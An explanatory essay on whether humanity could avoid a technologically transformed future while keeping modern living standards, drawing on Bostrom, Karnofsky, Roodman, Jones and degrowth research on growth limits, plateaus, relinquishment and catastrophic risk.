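# Can humanity avoid a technologically transformed future without giving up modern life?

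## What would it mean to avoid a transformed future and stay modern?

Writers on the long-run future of humanity disagree about whether people could choose to keep the world roughly as it is. A *transformed future* is one in which basic features of human life (lifespan, minds, work, who or what holds power) differ from today's at least as much as today's differ from a forager's. Some of these writers expect such a future sooner or later unless civilisation breaks down first. Others argue that laws, treaties and institutions help determine which technologies arrive, and when. Most of these writers now have AI in mind, especially *superintelligence*, or AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

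If the shift from foraging to modern life is the standard, only a very large change would count as a transformation. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) estimates that about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. The population reached one billion in 1835 and was above 6.6 billion in 2007, when he was writing. World life expectancy was by then 67 years, perhaps three times what it was in the Pleistocene. A normal lifespan of two centuries would be a change of that size, as would machines making the decisions that governments make now, but faster phones and richer cities would not.

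*Modern conditions* are roughly the health, energy use, knowledge and population that industrial societies have now. *Pre-modern conditions* are those before industrialisation, when most work was agrarian, child mortality was high and the world population was about one billion or fewer, some 85 per cent below the 2007 figure. A *plateau* is a lasting state in which technological capability stops rising and society stays modern. Politics, art and fashion could still change a great deal.

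### The dilemma

The strongest argument that humanity cannot avoid transformation and stay modern is a dilemma. Either technological development continues and eventually changes the human condition, or it stops and society can no longer stay modern.

The argument about continuing technological development relies on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. Where the sand is poured determines which piles grow first, but enough sand fills the whole box. A government might withhold money from a field for a century, but instruments and general understanding would improve elsewhere until a tiny effort could achieve what had once looked out of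 reach. Bostrom grants that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might keep inventing in general without ever developing one particular thing.

A shorter essay by Bostrom, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, gives two reasons to think that stopping technological progress would be ruinous. The first goes back to the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow the food supply and push most people back to subsistence. Malthus has been wrong so far because technology raised output faster than the population grew, and because people in rich countries began to have fewer children. But small families are not an evolutionary equilibrium. If conditions stayed the same for many generations, people with a strong desire for children would leave more descendants,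 and groups that prize large families would spread even faster. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women have nine children on average. Without new technology, output could not keep pace with the growing population.

His other reason is competition. If a country halts its own growth, its neighbours can keep growing, and they eventually become strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. Only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agent at the top, would have no outside competitors.

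The two reasons work on very different timescales. Rivals can overtake a country within decades, while selection for large families takes many generations and depends on nobody limiting births by law or custom. Malthusian population pressure is therefore a much bigger problem for a permanent halt than for a long one.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction: "if no one builds it, everyone dies." This argument is mostly about benefits that humanity would forgo. A society without them could still be as healthy and well supplied as it is today, so the argument does not show that stopping would destroy modern life.

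A society might also take a middle course, continuing with medicine, energy and farming while refusing one line of research. *Relinquishment* is a deliberate decision not to develop a technology that could be developed. The dilemma holds only if selective relinquishment cannot last. If the completion conjecture is true, it cannot, because progress in other fields keeps making the refused technology cheaper to develop. If the conjecture has exceptions, a society may be able to keep refusing some technologies while staying modern.

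### Bostrom's four families of scenarios

Bostrom sorts the long-run futures of humanity into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

Bostrom uses "extinction" to mean that humans die out and leave no successor. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. He cautions that such estimates may be skewed, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

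In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers but never rises far above its present level. Every collapse in the historical record was local, and other societies carried on. An endless worldwide cycle would need a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and Bostrom doubts that this could continue indefinitely.

The pattern is at least coherent over a shorter span. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated each of several scenarios 200 times over 1,000 years. Civilisation collapsed an average of nearly ten times in the Big Brother scenario and about 4.5 times in Sword of Damocles, but never in Golden Age or Out of Eden. These results depend heavily on the assumptions built into each scenario, so they provide little evidence of how likely any of the scenarios is.

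A plateau could come in two ways. Technology might stay close to its present level, which Bostrom finds implausible because it would break with long trends such as economic growth. Or it might rise for a while and then level off before it transforms anything. He looks for something that could cause the levelling off and considers three candidates:

- **Physical law.** Nothing in known physics appears to forbid the technologies in question.
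- **Difficulty.** A long series of feasible steps only takes a long time. To block the way for good, every route (biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and the rest) would have to run into a barrier that trial and error cannot pass.
- **Choice.** Humanity might decide to go no further. Enough people would have to want this. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground group, and it would have to hold for tens of thousands of years.

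Bostrom attaches one more condition to choice, which is that the means of enforcement must not themselves bring about a transformation. A surveillance system able to stop forbidden research everywhere, or a technology that changed what people want, might alter human life as deeply as the inventions it was meant to prevent.

Posthumanity is the remaining family. Bostrom uses the word for a condition with at least one of these characteristics:

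- a population above one trillion persons
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations
- most people having almost full control, most of the time, over what their senses take in
- human psychological suffering becoming rare
- any other change of comparable magnitude or profundity

Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. It does not require anyone to alter human biology, and its last item is broad enough to include a world run by machines. Its thresholds also differ from the changes since foraging, when population has grown about a thousandfold and life expectancy has tripled. A trillion people is only about 150 times the population of 2007, while 500 years is more than seven times the life expectancy of that year. A world where people live to 200 would therefore count as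 transformed when compared with the change since foraging, but it would not meet Bostrom's test for lifespan.

Bostrom's case against both collapse and plateau depends on very long stretches of time. If civilisation has a fixed chance *p* each century of leaving the present range, whether upwards or into extinction, the chance that it is still inside the range after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that chance is 95 per cent after 500 years, 37 per cent after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years. The argument makes an eternal plateau look very unlikely but gives almost no reason to doubt one that lasts for centuries. It also fails if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough over time, and Bostrom allows that a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance might help a plateau last.

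*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) divides the future differently but reaches a similar conclusion. Its nearest equivalent to a plateau is the "status quo trajectory", in which civilisation stays in broadly its current state into the distant future. The paper describes this as unlikely, especially given long-term astronomical processes, though those processes hardly matter over the next few hundred years.

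### Eventually, soon, or in one form

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will come eventually, that it will come soon, or that it will come in one particular form. They often switch between these meanings, although different evidence is relevant to each.

The completion conjecture is a claim about what will happen eventually, which can make it safer than a forecast for next year. Bostrom compares it to a traveller whose location is unpredictable after one hour but who will predictably be at her destination after five. To refute the conjecture, one would have to show that the technology is impossible or that people could refuse it permanently, so a fifty-year ban would not refute it.

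A claim that something will happen "soon" should specify a date. In *On Inevitability* (2026), a blogger proposes replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years, and denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. Progress at the frontier depends on very few companies, a small pool of experts and hundreds of billions of dollars, and the blogger doubts that anything so centralised can be beyond the reach of regulators. The blogger also rightly warns against sliding between meanings of "inevitable". Machines may be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but that is no reason to build them today, just as the certainty of dying someday is no reason to die today.

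Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever it chooses now. This is a strong version of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and society adapts to it. Bostrom's conjecture is much weaker, since it leaves open the order and timing of inventions and the laws governing their use. Scenario builders often reject determinism outright. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), for example, uses methods that treat technology and society as shaping each other.

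Bostrom says that people may obtain a basic capability and then use it in various ways, or not use it at all. Even a complete set of capabilities would therefore not determine what kind of world people live in.

Human cloning shows how much depends on which claim is at issue. According to Barnett and colleagues, it became technologically feasible about one human generation ago, and the world has stopped it. So "soon" was false, at least for anyone who expected cloning to follow promptly once it was possible. "Eventually" remains untested, because a generation is a short time, and Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would need decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. "In this form" may fail even if parents can one day choose a child's genes, because they might edit embryos instead of cloning. Laboratories could also master cloning while almost no one had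 a cloned child, and daily life would then look much as it does now.

### Why AI made the question urgent

AI has moved the question from the far future to the next few years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also held that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. In a passage that Eli Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build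 its own successor without human help but might be able to in the near future. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. Both men think that time is short, but they disagree about whether anyone can stop AI development. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and, in the same post, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

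### What would count as a yes

Extinction and recurrent collapse would both prevent a transformed future, but neither would preserve modern life. For the answer to the title question to be a full yes, health, energy use, knowledge and population must stay at roughly modern levels or better, and no basic feature of life can change as much from now on as it has since people lived as foragers. Whatever maintains these conditions must last as long as civilisation does and must not itself amount to a transformation. Some technologies could still advance. For example, a world that kept improving its vaccines and power stations but never built superintelligence would qualify, provided that nothing else transformed it.

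A halt of several centuries would count as avoiding a transformed future in a weaker sense, though a substantial one for everyone now alive and many generations after them. A delay of a year or two would not count, but it could still matter a great deal to how a transformation turns out. Amodei believes that even a delay this short could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to make AI systems safe.

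## Can the world simply carry on as it is?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that the world economy cannot keep growing by a few per cent a year. That would rule out the most obvious way to stay modern. Steady growth feels normal because everyone alive grew up with it, but it is only a couple of centuries old. A logarithmic chart of world output since 1950 shows a straight line, which makes more of the same look like the natural forecast, but if the chart starts in 5000 BC, the line gets steeper until it is nearly vertical.

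### Growth against the size of the galaxy

Karnofsky assumes growth of 2 per cent a year after inflation, which is roughly the recent pace of the richest economies and a little below the world average. At that rate, output doubles about every 35 years. In 8,200 years, which is less time than has passed since farming began, it would grow to about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

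The argument is older than Karnofsky's essay, and he credits the blog where it appeared. In *Limits to growth* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson started from a world economy that doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7 per cent a year. After ten thousand years, output would have multiplied by 10²⁰⁰, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), the writer Magnus Vinding points out that after 3,000 years each atom would already have to support one person.

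Energy use cannot keep growing at its historical rate indefinitely. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011), the physicist Tom Murphy found that energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. For the world, he started from 12 terawatts and assumed growth of 2.3 per cent a year, which means a tenfold rise every century. At that rate, covering all land with solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency would meet demand for 275 years. Panels of 100 per cent efficiency over land and sea would meet it for 400 years, and a shell of them around the Sun for about 1,350. After about 2,500 years, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy.

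Nuclear fusion would not get around this. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. After 400 years of such growth, fusion plants would release about as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. The heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating twice as much would require a temperature about 19 per cent higher, or roughly 55°C above today's average. Murphy admits in the same Do the Math post that his premise is easy to attack, chiefly because energy use may not need to keep growing once the population stabilises. He was trying to show that growth must end and did not expect anyone to build the shell around the Sun.

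### Does value need atoms?

Economic value can grow faster than the use of materials. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On* gave the examples of a good computer game and an opera broadcast by radio, which add value while using very little material. One commenter proposed that information was the real limit. The Bekenstein bound, a formula from physics, gives the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, which for Earth is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Another commenter calculated that an economy starting from a single bit and growing by 2 per cent a year would pass that limit in about 8,700 years, and a third put the figure for the whole galaxy at about 12,400 years. Measuring by information therefore postpones the end of growth by a few thousand years at most.

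But a limit on information is not a limit on value, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued against Hanson in 2009. Even if matter can take only finitely many distinguishable states, nobody knows how much the best of them would be worth, and Ord allowed that some might have infinite value.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replied by asking what such values would mean for a person. Suppose one experience were worth 10⁷¹ times the world's annual output. Someone indifferent to risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. He also imagines a "perfect year", in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is slightly higher because he puts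 ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become some 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky agreed on the forum that the comparison with atoms is an intuition pump, and he does not present the argument as a proof. He also has to assume that economic growth measures everything people value. But gross domestic product (GDP) adds up market prices, so a good that becomes almost free can nearly vanish from the total while making everyone better off. GDP figures over thousands of years might be a poor measure of how people live.

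Even so, the objection does not support the hope that the world can carry on as it is. If value doubled every 35 years for 8,000 years in a limited amount of matter, people would have to live and feel in ways no human has known. Karnofsky thinks this would require re-engineering human experience, which would itself be a transformed future.

### Explosion, stagnation and collapse

Karnofsky sees three main alternatives to steady growth. Growth could speed up until it hits physical limits, slow down and stop, or end in a catastrophe after which the economy never again grows as fast as it does now. Even if growth sped up, it would eventually have to slow down. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

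Of the three, only stagnation could leave modern life recognisable, and only if growth ended fairly early. At 2 per cent growth a year, the economy would be about seven times larger after a century and about 20,000 times larger after five centuries. An economy of that size is physically possible, but it is hard to believe that basic features of life would stay the same in it.

Karnofsky considers stagnation less likely than an explosion, because growth has accelerated over history as a whole. His main evidence is the statistical model in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The early figures are rough. The series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence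 income of $400, and ends at about $74 trillion.

Over that span, the larger the economy was, the faster it tended to grow. In its simplest form, such a relationship is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*¹⁺ᵇ

where *Y* is output, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. If *b* were zero, growth would be exponential, with a fixed doubling time. With *b* above zero, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and *Y* reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to allow for events such as the Black Death and ran the fitted model forward thousands of times from 2019. Almost every run exploded. The median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

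Roodman shows that this absurd-looking result follows from fairly ordinary economics. Imagine an economy that makes one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If people reinvest enough to double all four, output quadruples, because the economy has twice as much labour, capital and skills, and better technology gets twice as much from them. The next round of reinvestment is four times as large, so each input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. The economist Robert Solow avoided this runaway growth in his standard model by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy does. Roodman finds this implausible for technology, since richer societies spend more on research.

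He does not expect infinite output, because he thinks an infinity is a sign that a model has left the conditions where it works and neglected something that will become important. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable, so output could fall as well as spike.

### A pause or a new pattern?

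Other researchers also found that growth accelerated over most of history. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports faster-than-exponential growth in world GDP from year 0 to 2000. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes an even steeper curve up to 1973. In that model, population rises towards infinity as a fixed date approaches, and the surplus each person produces rises in proportion to population. The total surplus therefore grows with the square of the population.

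The recent data look different. According to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), growth in world GDP is now close to exponential, at a rate that tends towards 2.5 per cent a year. Roodman's own tests show the same break, since his model underestimates the growth of the nineteenth century and overestimates growth since 1990. He says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so, and notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

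An older forecast of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, but the curve had fitted the past well. The annual population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved.

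For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Over the last century or so, people in most of the world began having fewer children as they grew richer, which weakened this feedback. AI might restore it. If companies could turn money into more researchers by copying software, a larger economy would again mean more minds working on new technology. Karnofsky's case for an economic explosion depends on something like this, whether advanced AI or digital copies of people. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route. The long-run growth curve alone cannot show that such technology will exist soon.

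So far the economy has not followed the curve. Extending Roodman's simplest trend line gives an output of $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019. World growth has not come near that in any year since. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), a later version of the work, still gives a median explosion date of 2047. Roodman contrasts this with what he calls a reasonable "inside view", a forecast from present circumstances, in which growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less because population growth should slow or stop by 2100 and poorer countries will have less catching up to do.

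### Why a halt at today's level would be odd

Bostrom argues that the world is unlikely to stay near its present level, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity had reached its final condition just now, in the middle of the fastest change in recorded history. His argument does not assume that humanity will colonize the galaxy or that progress will become explosive. If growth had continued at the rate of the previous half-century, the world would have been seven times richer by 2050 than when he wrote, and almost 50 times richer by 2100. These multiples now look high, but even at 3 per cent a year from 2007, the world would be about 3.6 times richer in 2050 and 16 times richer in 2100.

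Bostrom also points to technologies that people can already foresee. If doctors could keep the body's risk of death at the level of a 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about a thousand years. Drugs or brain implants might let people adjust their moods and characters. He asks sceptics whether they doubt that such technologies are possible or only that they will come soon, and whether they would still bet against them over 200 or 10,000 years. This part of his argument holds even if economic growth slows, because a treatment for ageing could transform human life without making the world economy much bigger. It includes no dates, however, and some of the treatments may be much harder to develop than they sound.

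Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that the alternatives to such forecasts are strange too. He is responding to the common objection that it seems suspicious for anyone to live at so special a time. He thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity this century and that civilisation could then spread through the galaxy. Someone more conservative might expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000. The difference is too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and people alive today would still be among the very first of all who will ever live. A sceptic who says it will never happen must be very confident about the limits of technology, about what future people will choose, or about their extinction.

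Karnofsky gives the sceptical possibilities a combined chance of more than 50 per cent, so he does not treat expansion as certain. His argument weakens the objection that a transformed future is too strange to believe, but it does not show which strange future is coming. Whether the change comes in 50 years or 100,000 matters most to people making decisions now, but the difference is too small to see on his timeline.

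### The case for gradual change

Most economists expect growth to slow. Vinding makes the fullest case against explosive growth. His *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites long-range projections in which growth in income per person keeps falling in most countries. It also relies on research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find. Many machines have little room for improvement. Electric motors already turn about 90 per cent of their energy into useful work, so they cannot become ten times more efficient. The world's fastest supercomputers have been falling behind their earlier trend since about 2013.

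Vinding thinks the fastest growth may already be over. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in 1965. By the 2010s it had doubled three times but was growing at little more than half that rate. Earlier in history, three doublings had normally brought faster growth. In his 2017 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he sketched what would happen if growth declined as gradually as it had risen. The annual rate would fall to 1 per cent around 2082 and to 0.13 per cent by 2992, when the economy would be 32 times its size in 2012. He offers this as a possibility that deserves some weight, and he accepts that the present slowdown could be temporary.

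If growth did fade in this way, it would never reach the limits that Karnofsky and Murphy describe. The world might become much richer over a thousand years and then almost stop growing, with no explosion and no collapse. But Hanson wrote, in a passage that Econlib (2009) reprinted, that incomes must fall once the economy grows more slowly than the population could. This is Bostrom's Malthusian argument, which assumes that nobody limits births.

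Later events have undercut some of Vinding's evidence about AI. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown exponentially from 2012 to 2018, and he believed that it had then stopped growing. He doubted that companies could afford to continue, because the AI laboratory DeepMind had lost more than a billion dollars in three years. But companies kept building larger systems, and the leading ones now spend far more than DeepMind lost. Progress in individual chips slowed, but companies could buy more of them.

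His objection to Roodman's model has held up better. He observed that growth rates from 1600 to 1970 were nearly all higher than the model predicted, while those from 1980 to 2019 were all lower, and increasingly so. Because the model keeps missing in the same direction for decades, it is a weak basis for a forecast of 2047.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. By "normal" they mean that people can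 remain in control and that institutions will have time to adapt. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

The events of 2026 challenge this view more than they challenge the forecasts of slow economic growth. Amodei reports that AI progress has sped up drastically because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which is the kind of feedback that explosive growth would need. If he is right, human researchers may no longer set the pace at which new methods are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that hospitals, courts and factories still change at a human pace. The obstacles they describe would weaken if AI systems could do whole jobs, because new companies could then start without the old workers or routines. Such a change would appear in world output, which has not yet grown explosively.

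Even if new technologies spread slowly, the world might not stay as it is. Electricity took decades to spread and still changed how most people lived and worked. A series of similar technologies could together transform the world without any sudden jump in growth.

The arithmetic rules out endless growth at today's rate, but it does not show that transformation is near or that a modern society without growth is impossible.

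## Could a society stop growing or inventing and remain modern?

An end to growth can mean that an economy stops increasing its output, stops increasing its use of energy and materials, or stops producing new technology. Each can happen without the others. A rich country with level output could still invent better machines and let people work shorter hours, and a poor country could grow for decades using only techniques that richer countries already have. A plateau requires technological capability to stop rising, which hardly any critic of economic growth has asked for.

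John Stuart Mill thought a society could stop growing and still invent. Economists before him had mostly dreaded the "stationary state", in which capital and population no longer grow. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he welcomed it, at least for rich countries, which he thought needed better distribution of wealth more than they needed higher production. He hoped that new machines would at last shorten people's work. In the 1970s, the American economist Herman Daly developed the idea into steady-state economics. Daly wanted a constant population and a constant stock of goods, maintained by a flow of materials small enough for nature to replace and absorb, but he put no limit on knowledge.

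### How much energy a decent life takes

Output or energy use could fall a long way before people in rich countries lost the essentials of modern life. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and Rao (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, estimated the least energy that could give everyone in the world a decent material life in 2050. They added up the final energy (the energy that reaches homes, vehicles and factories) that very efficient technology would use to meet needs such as food, housing, health care, schooling and transport. The estimate covers 50 litres of clean water per person a day, homes at about 20°C all year, access to a computer, and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel per person a year.

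The total came to about 15 gigajoules per person per year. At that level, ten billion people could live on roughly as much energy as the world used in the 1960s, when the population was about a third as large. The team compared this total with actual consumption in 119 countries. According to the University of Leeds' *Decent living for all does not have to cost the Earth*, the heaviest users could cut their energy use by nearly 95 per cent and still provide decent living standards. Non-fossil sources supplied only 17 per cent of the world's final energy, but that was already nearly half of what ten billion people would need to live decently.

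Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?* (2024). They calculated that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world now uses. Hickel and Steinberger also co-wrote a 2025 review of "post-growth" research in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, led by Giorgos Kallis. The review covers both economic models that test how a country could manage without growth and the ways jobs and public services now depend on rising GDP. It leaves open how a country would make the political transition.

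These studies describe what is technically possible under favourable assumptions. In their scenarios, everyone gets a similar, modest share of energy, but no large country has ever distributed energy that way. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues say that their scenario needs advanced technologies as well as much lower demand, so their result is much better evidence that an economy could stop growing than that it could stop innovating. People in such a world would have warm homes, hospitals and computers, but would use far less energy than people in industrial countries use today.

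The economist Wim Naudé thinks that no society will choose this path. In *Melancholy Hues* (2023), he argues that deliberately shrinking the economy is a costly way to cut carbon emissions, would mean austerity for the working class and is politically infeasible. He also doubts that "green growth" can keep raising output while reducing its environmental burden enough. His objections about austerity apply mainly to shrinking an economy, so a country that let its output level off would avoid some of them. Naudé expects a collapse, which he hopes people can manage, and then a future that is also transformed, with an economy as different from today's as industrial society was from foraging.

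### Inventing to stay in place

A society content with its standard of living might still need new inventions to keep it. Naudé's history of fertiliser gives an example. Before the twentieth century, farmers relied on manure, and in the nineteenth they imported so much guano from Peru that countries fought wars over it. Between 1908 and 1913, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Naudé cites an estimate that fertiliser made this way fed 48 per cent of the world's people in 2008. If invention had stopped in 1900, the world could hardly feed its present population.

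A halt in technology today would start from a better position, because some replacements for scarce or harmful resources already exist. People can build far more solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors without inventing anything fundamentally new, so the shift away from fossil fuels could continue. But some industries still lack cheap alternatives, and a warming climate may create problems that existing crops and buildings cannot handle.

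Drug resistance is harder to deal with because bacteria keep evolving. The more often doctors and farmers use an antibiotic, the more they favour the bacteria that survive it. Careful use slows resistance, but a fixed set of drugs would gradually work less well, and routine operations would become more dangerous. To keep medicine at its present level, people need new drugs or other ways to prevent and treat infections.

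In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. He worries that technology might stagnate at an unsustainable level, where people could destroy themselves or exhaust their resources but lacked the means to make themselves safe. The comparison fits a society that stops all research, but it is weaker against selective relinquishment, which would still allow a search for new antibiotics. However, Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that such research would gradually undermine that relinquishment.

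Know-how can also disappear. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out that people in Tasmania lost some of their technology over thousands of years of isolation, and that the smaller population of nearby Flinders Island died out (discussed in Charles Jones, *The End of Economic Growth?*, 2022). Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole. The world has billions of people and written records, so it is better protected than an island of foragers. But a modern industry may depend on skills that very few people have, and they keep those skills by practising them.

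### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Jones studied a slowdown that could happen without anyone choosing it. Growth theories usually assume that new ideas come from people and that anyone can use an idea once it exists. They also tend to assume a constant or growing population. Jones asked what would happen if the population shrank. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In the United Nations data he used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

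In the simplest version of his model, everyone both works and occasionally has ideas. If *A* is the stock of useful knowledge and *N* is the population, then

output = *AN*

growth rate of *A* = *αN*

where *α* is a constant. Income per person is output divided by *N*, so it equals *A*. With a constant population, knowledge and income grow at a constant rate forever. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate falls by 1 per cent a year as well. Suppose that income is growing by 1 per cent at the start. It grows by slightly less the next year and less again the year after, and all this future growth adds up to a finite amount. Income levels off at e (about 2.7) times where it began.

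The outlook is worse if new ideas get harder to find, as research on many industries suggests. In this version, the growth rate also falls as knowledge accumulates:

growth rate of *A* = *αN* / *A*ᵝ

Jones takes *β* to be about 3 in one case and, with a slightly different equation, about 2 in another. Income then levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above its starting point, and knowledge gets halfway to its final level in 85 to 133 years. Jones calls this outcome, in which technology levels off while the population keeps shrinking, the Empty Planet. If the population declined by 1 per cent a year, a world of eight billion people would fall below one billion in about 210 years and to some 360,000 after a thousand.

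Even a government that wanted more births might act too late. In the model, parents have too few children because they do not consider that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone. A planner who corrected this early enough could return the world to growing population and income. After a long decline, however, new ideas add so little to the existing stock that the planner has hardly more reason than the parents to want extra children. The decline can then continue even under the best available policy.

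If a population is small but constant, rather than shrinking, people keep having new ideas and living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. By Jones's second equation, with *β* at 3 and growth starting at 1 per cent a year, income would be about three times its starting level after 1,000 years and just under seven times after 10,000. Mill's stationary state would look something like this if ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth this slow is close to a plateau, although one of the few new inventions could still transform the world.

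Keeping the population constant would be difficult. The evolutionary argument that led Bostrom to expect overcrowding also applies here. Jones gives the example of the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Over many generations, such groups could reverse the decline. To avoid both an empty planet and an overcrowded one, a society would have to keep births near replacement for as long as the plateau lasted.

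For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* suggests that AI systems doing research would change this result too. A shrinking society could then keep inventing, but it would have handed a basic part of human work to machines.

### The danger of waiting

A society that maintained its population, supplies and skills might still destroy itself with the technology it already had. Bostrom distinguished in 2014 between two kinds of danger. *State risk* builds up the longer a dangerous condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. *Transition risk* comes from making a change, such as using a technology for the first time when nobody knows its effects. The economist Li Gan applies the distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's model, slower development does not make each advance less dangerous, and it adds state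 risk by spreading the advances over more months. A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

Small yearly risks of catastrophe add up over long periods, as the chances of leaving a plateau do. The table shows the chance of survival at three levels of risk.

| Yearly risk | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
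| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The figure of 0.1 per cent comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it as a rough value for the present danger of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Nobody has measured this danger, and the table shows how much depends on its size. Nearly all of the danger comes from things people have made. The paper cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, which would leave a 99 per cent chance of surviving them for 10,000 years.

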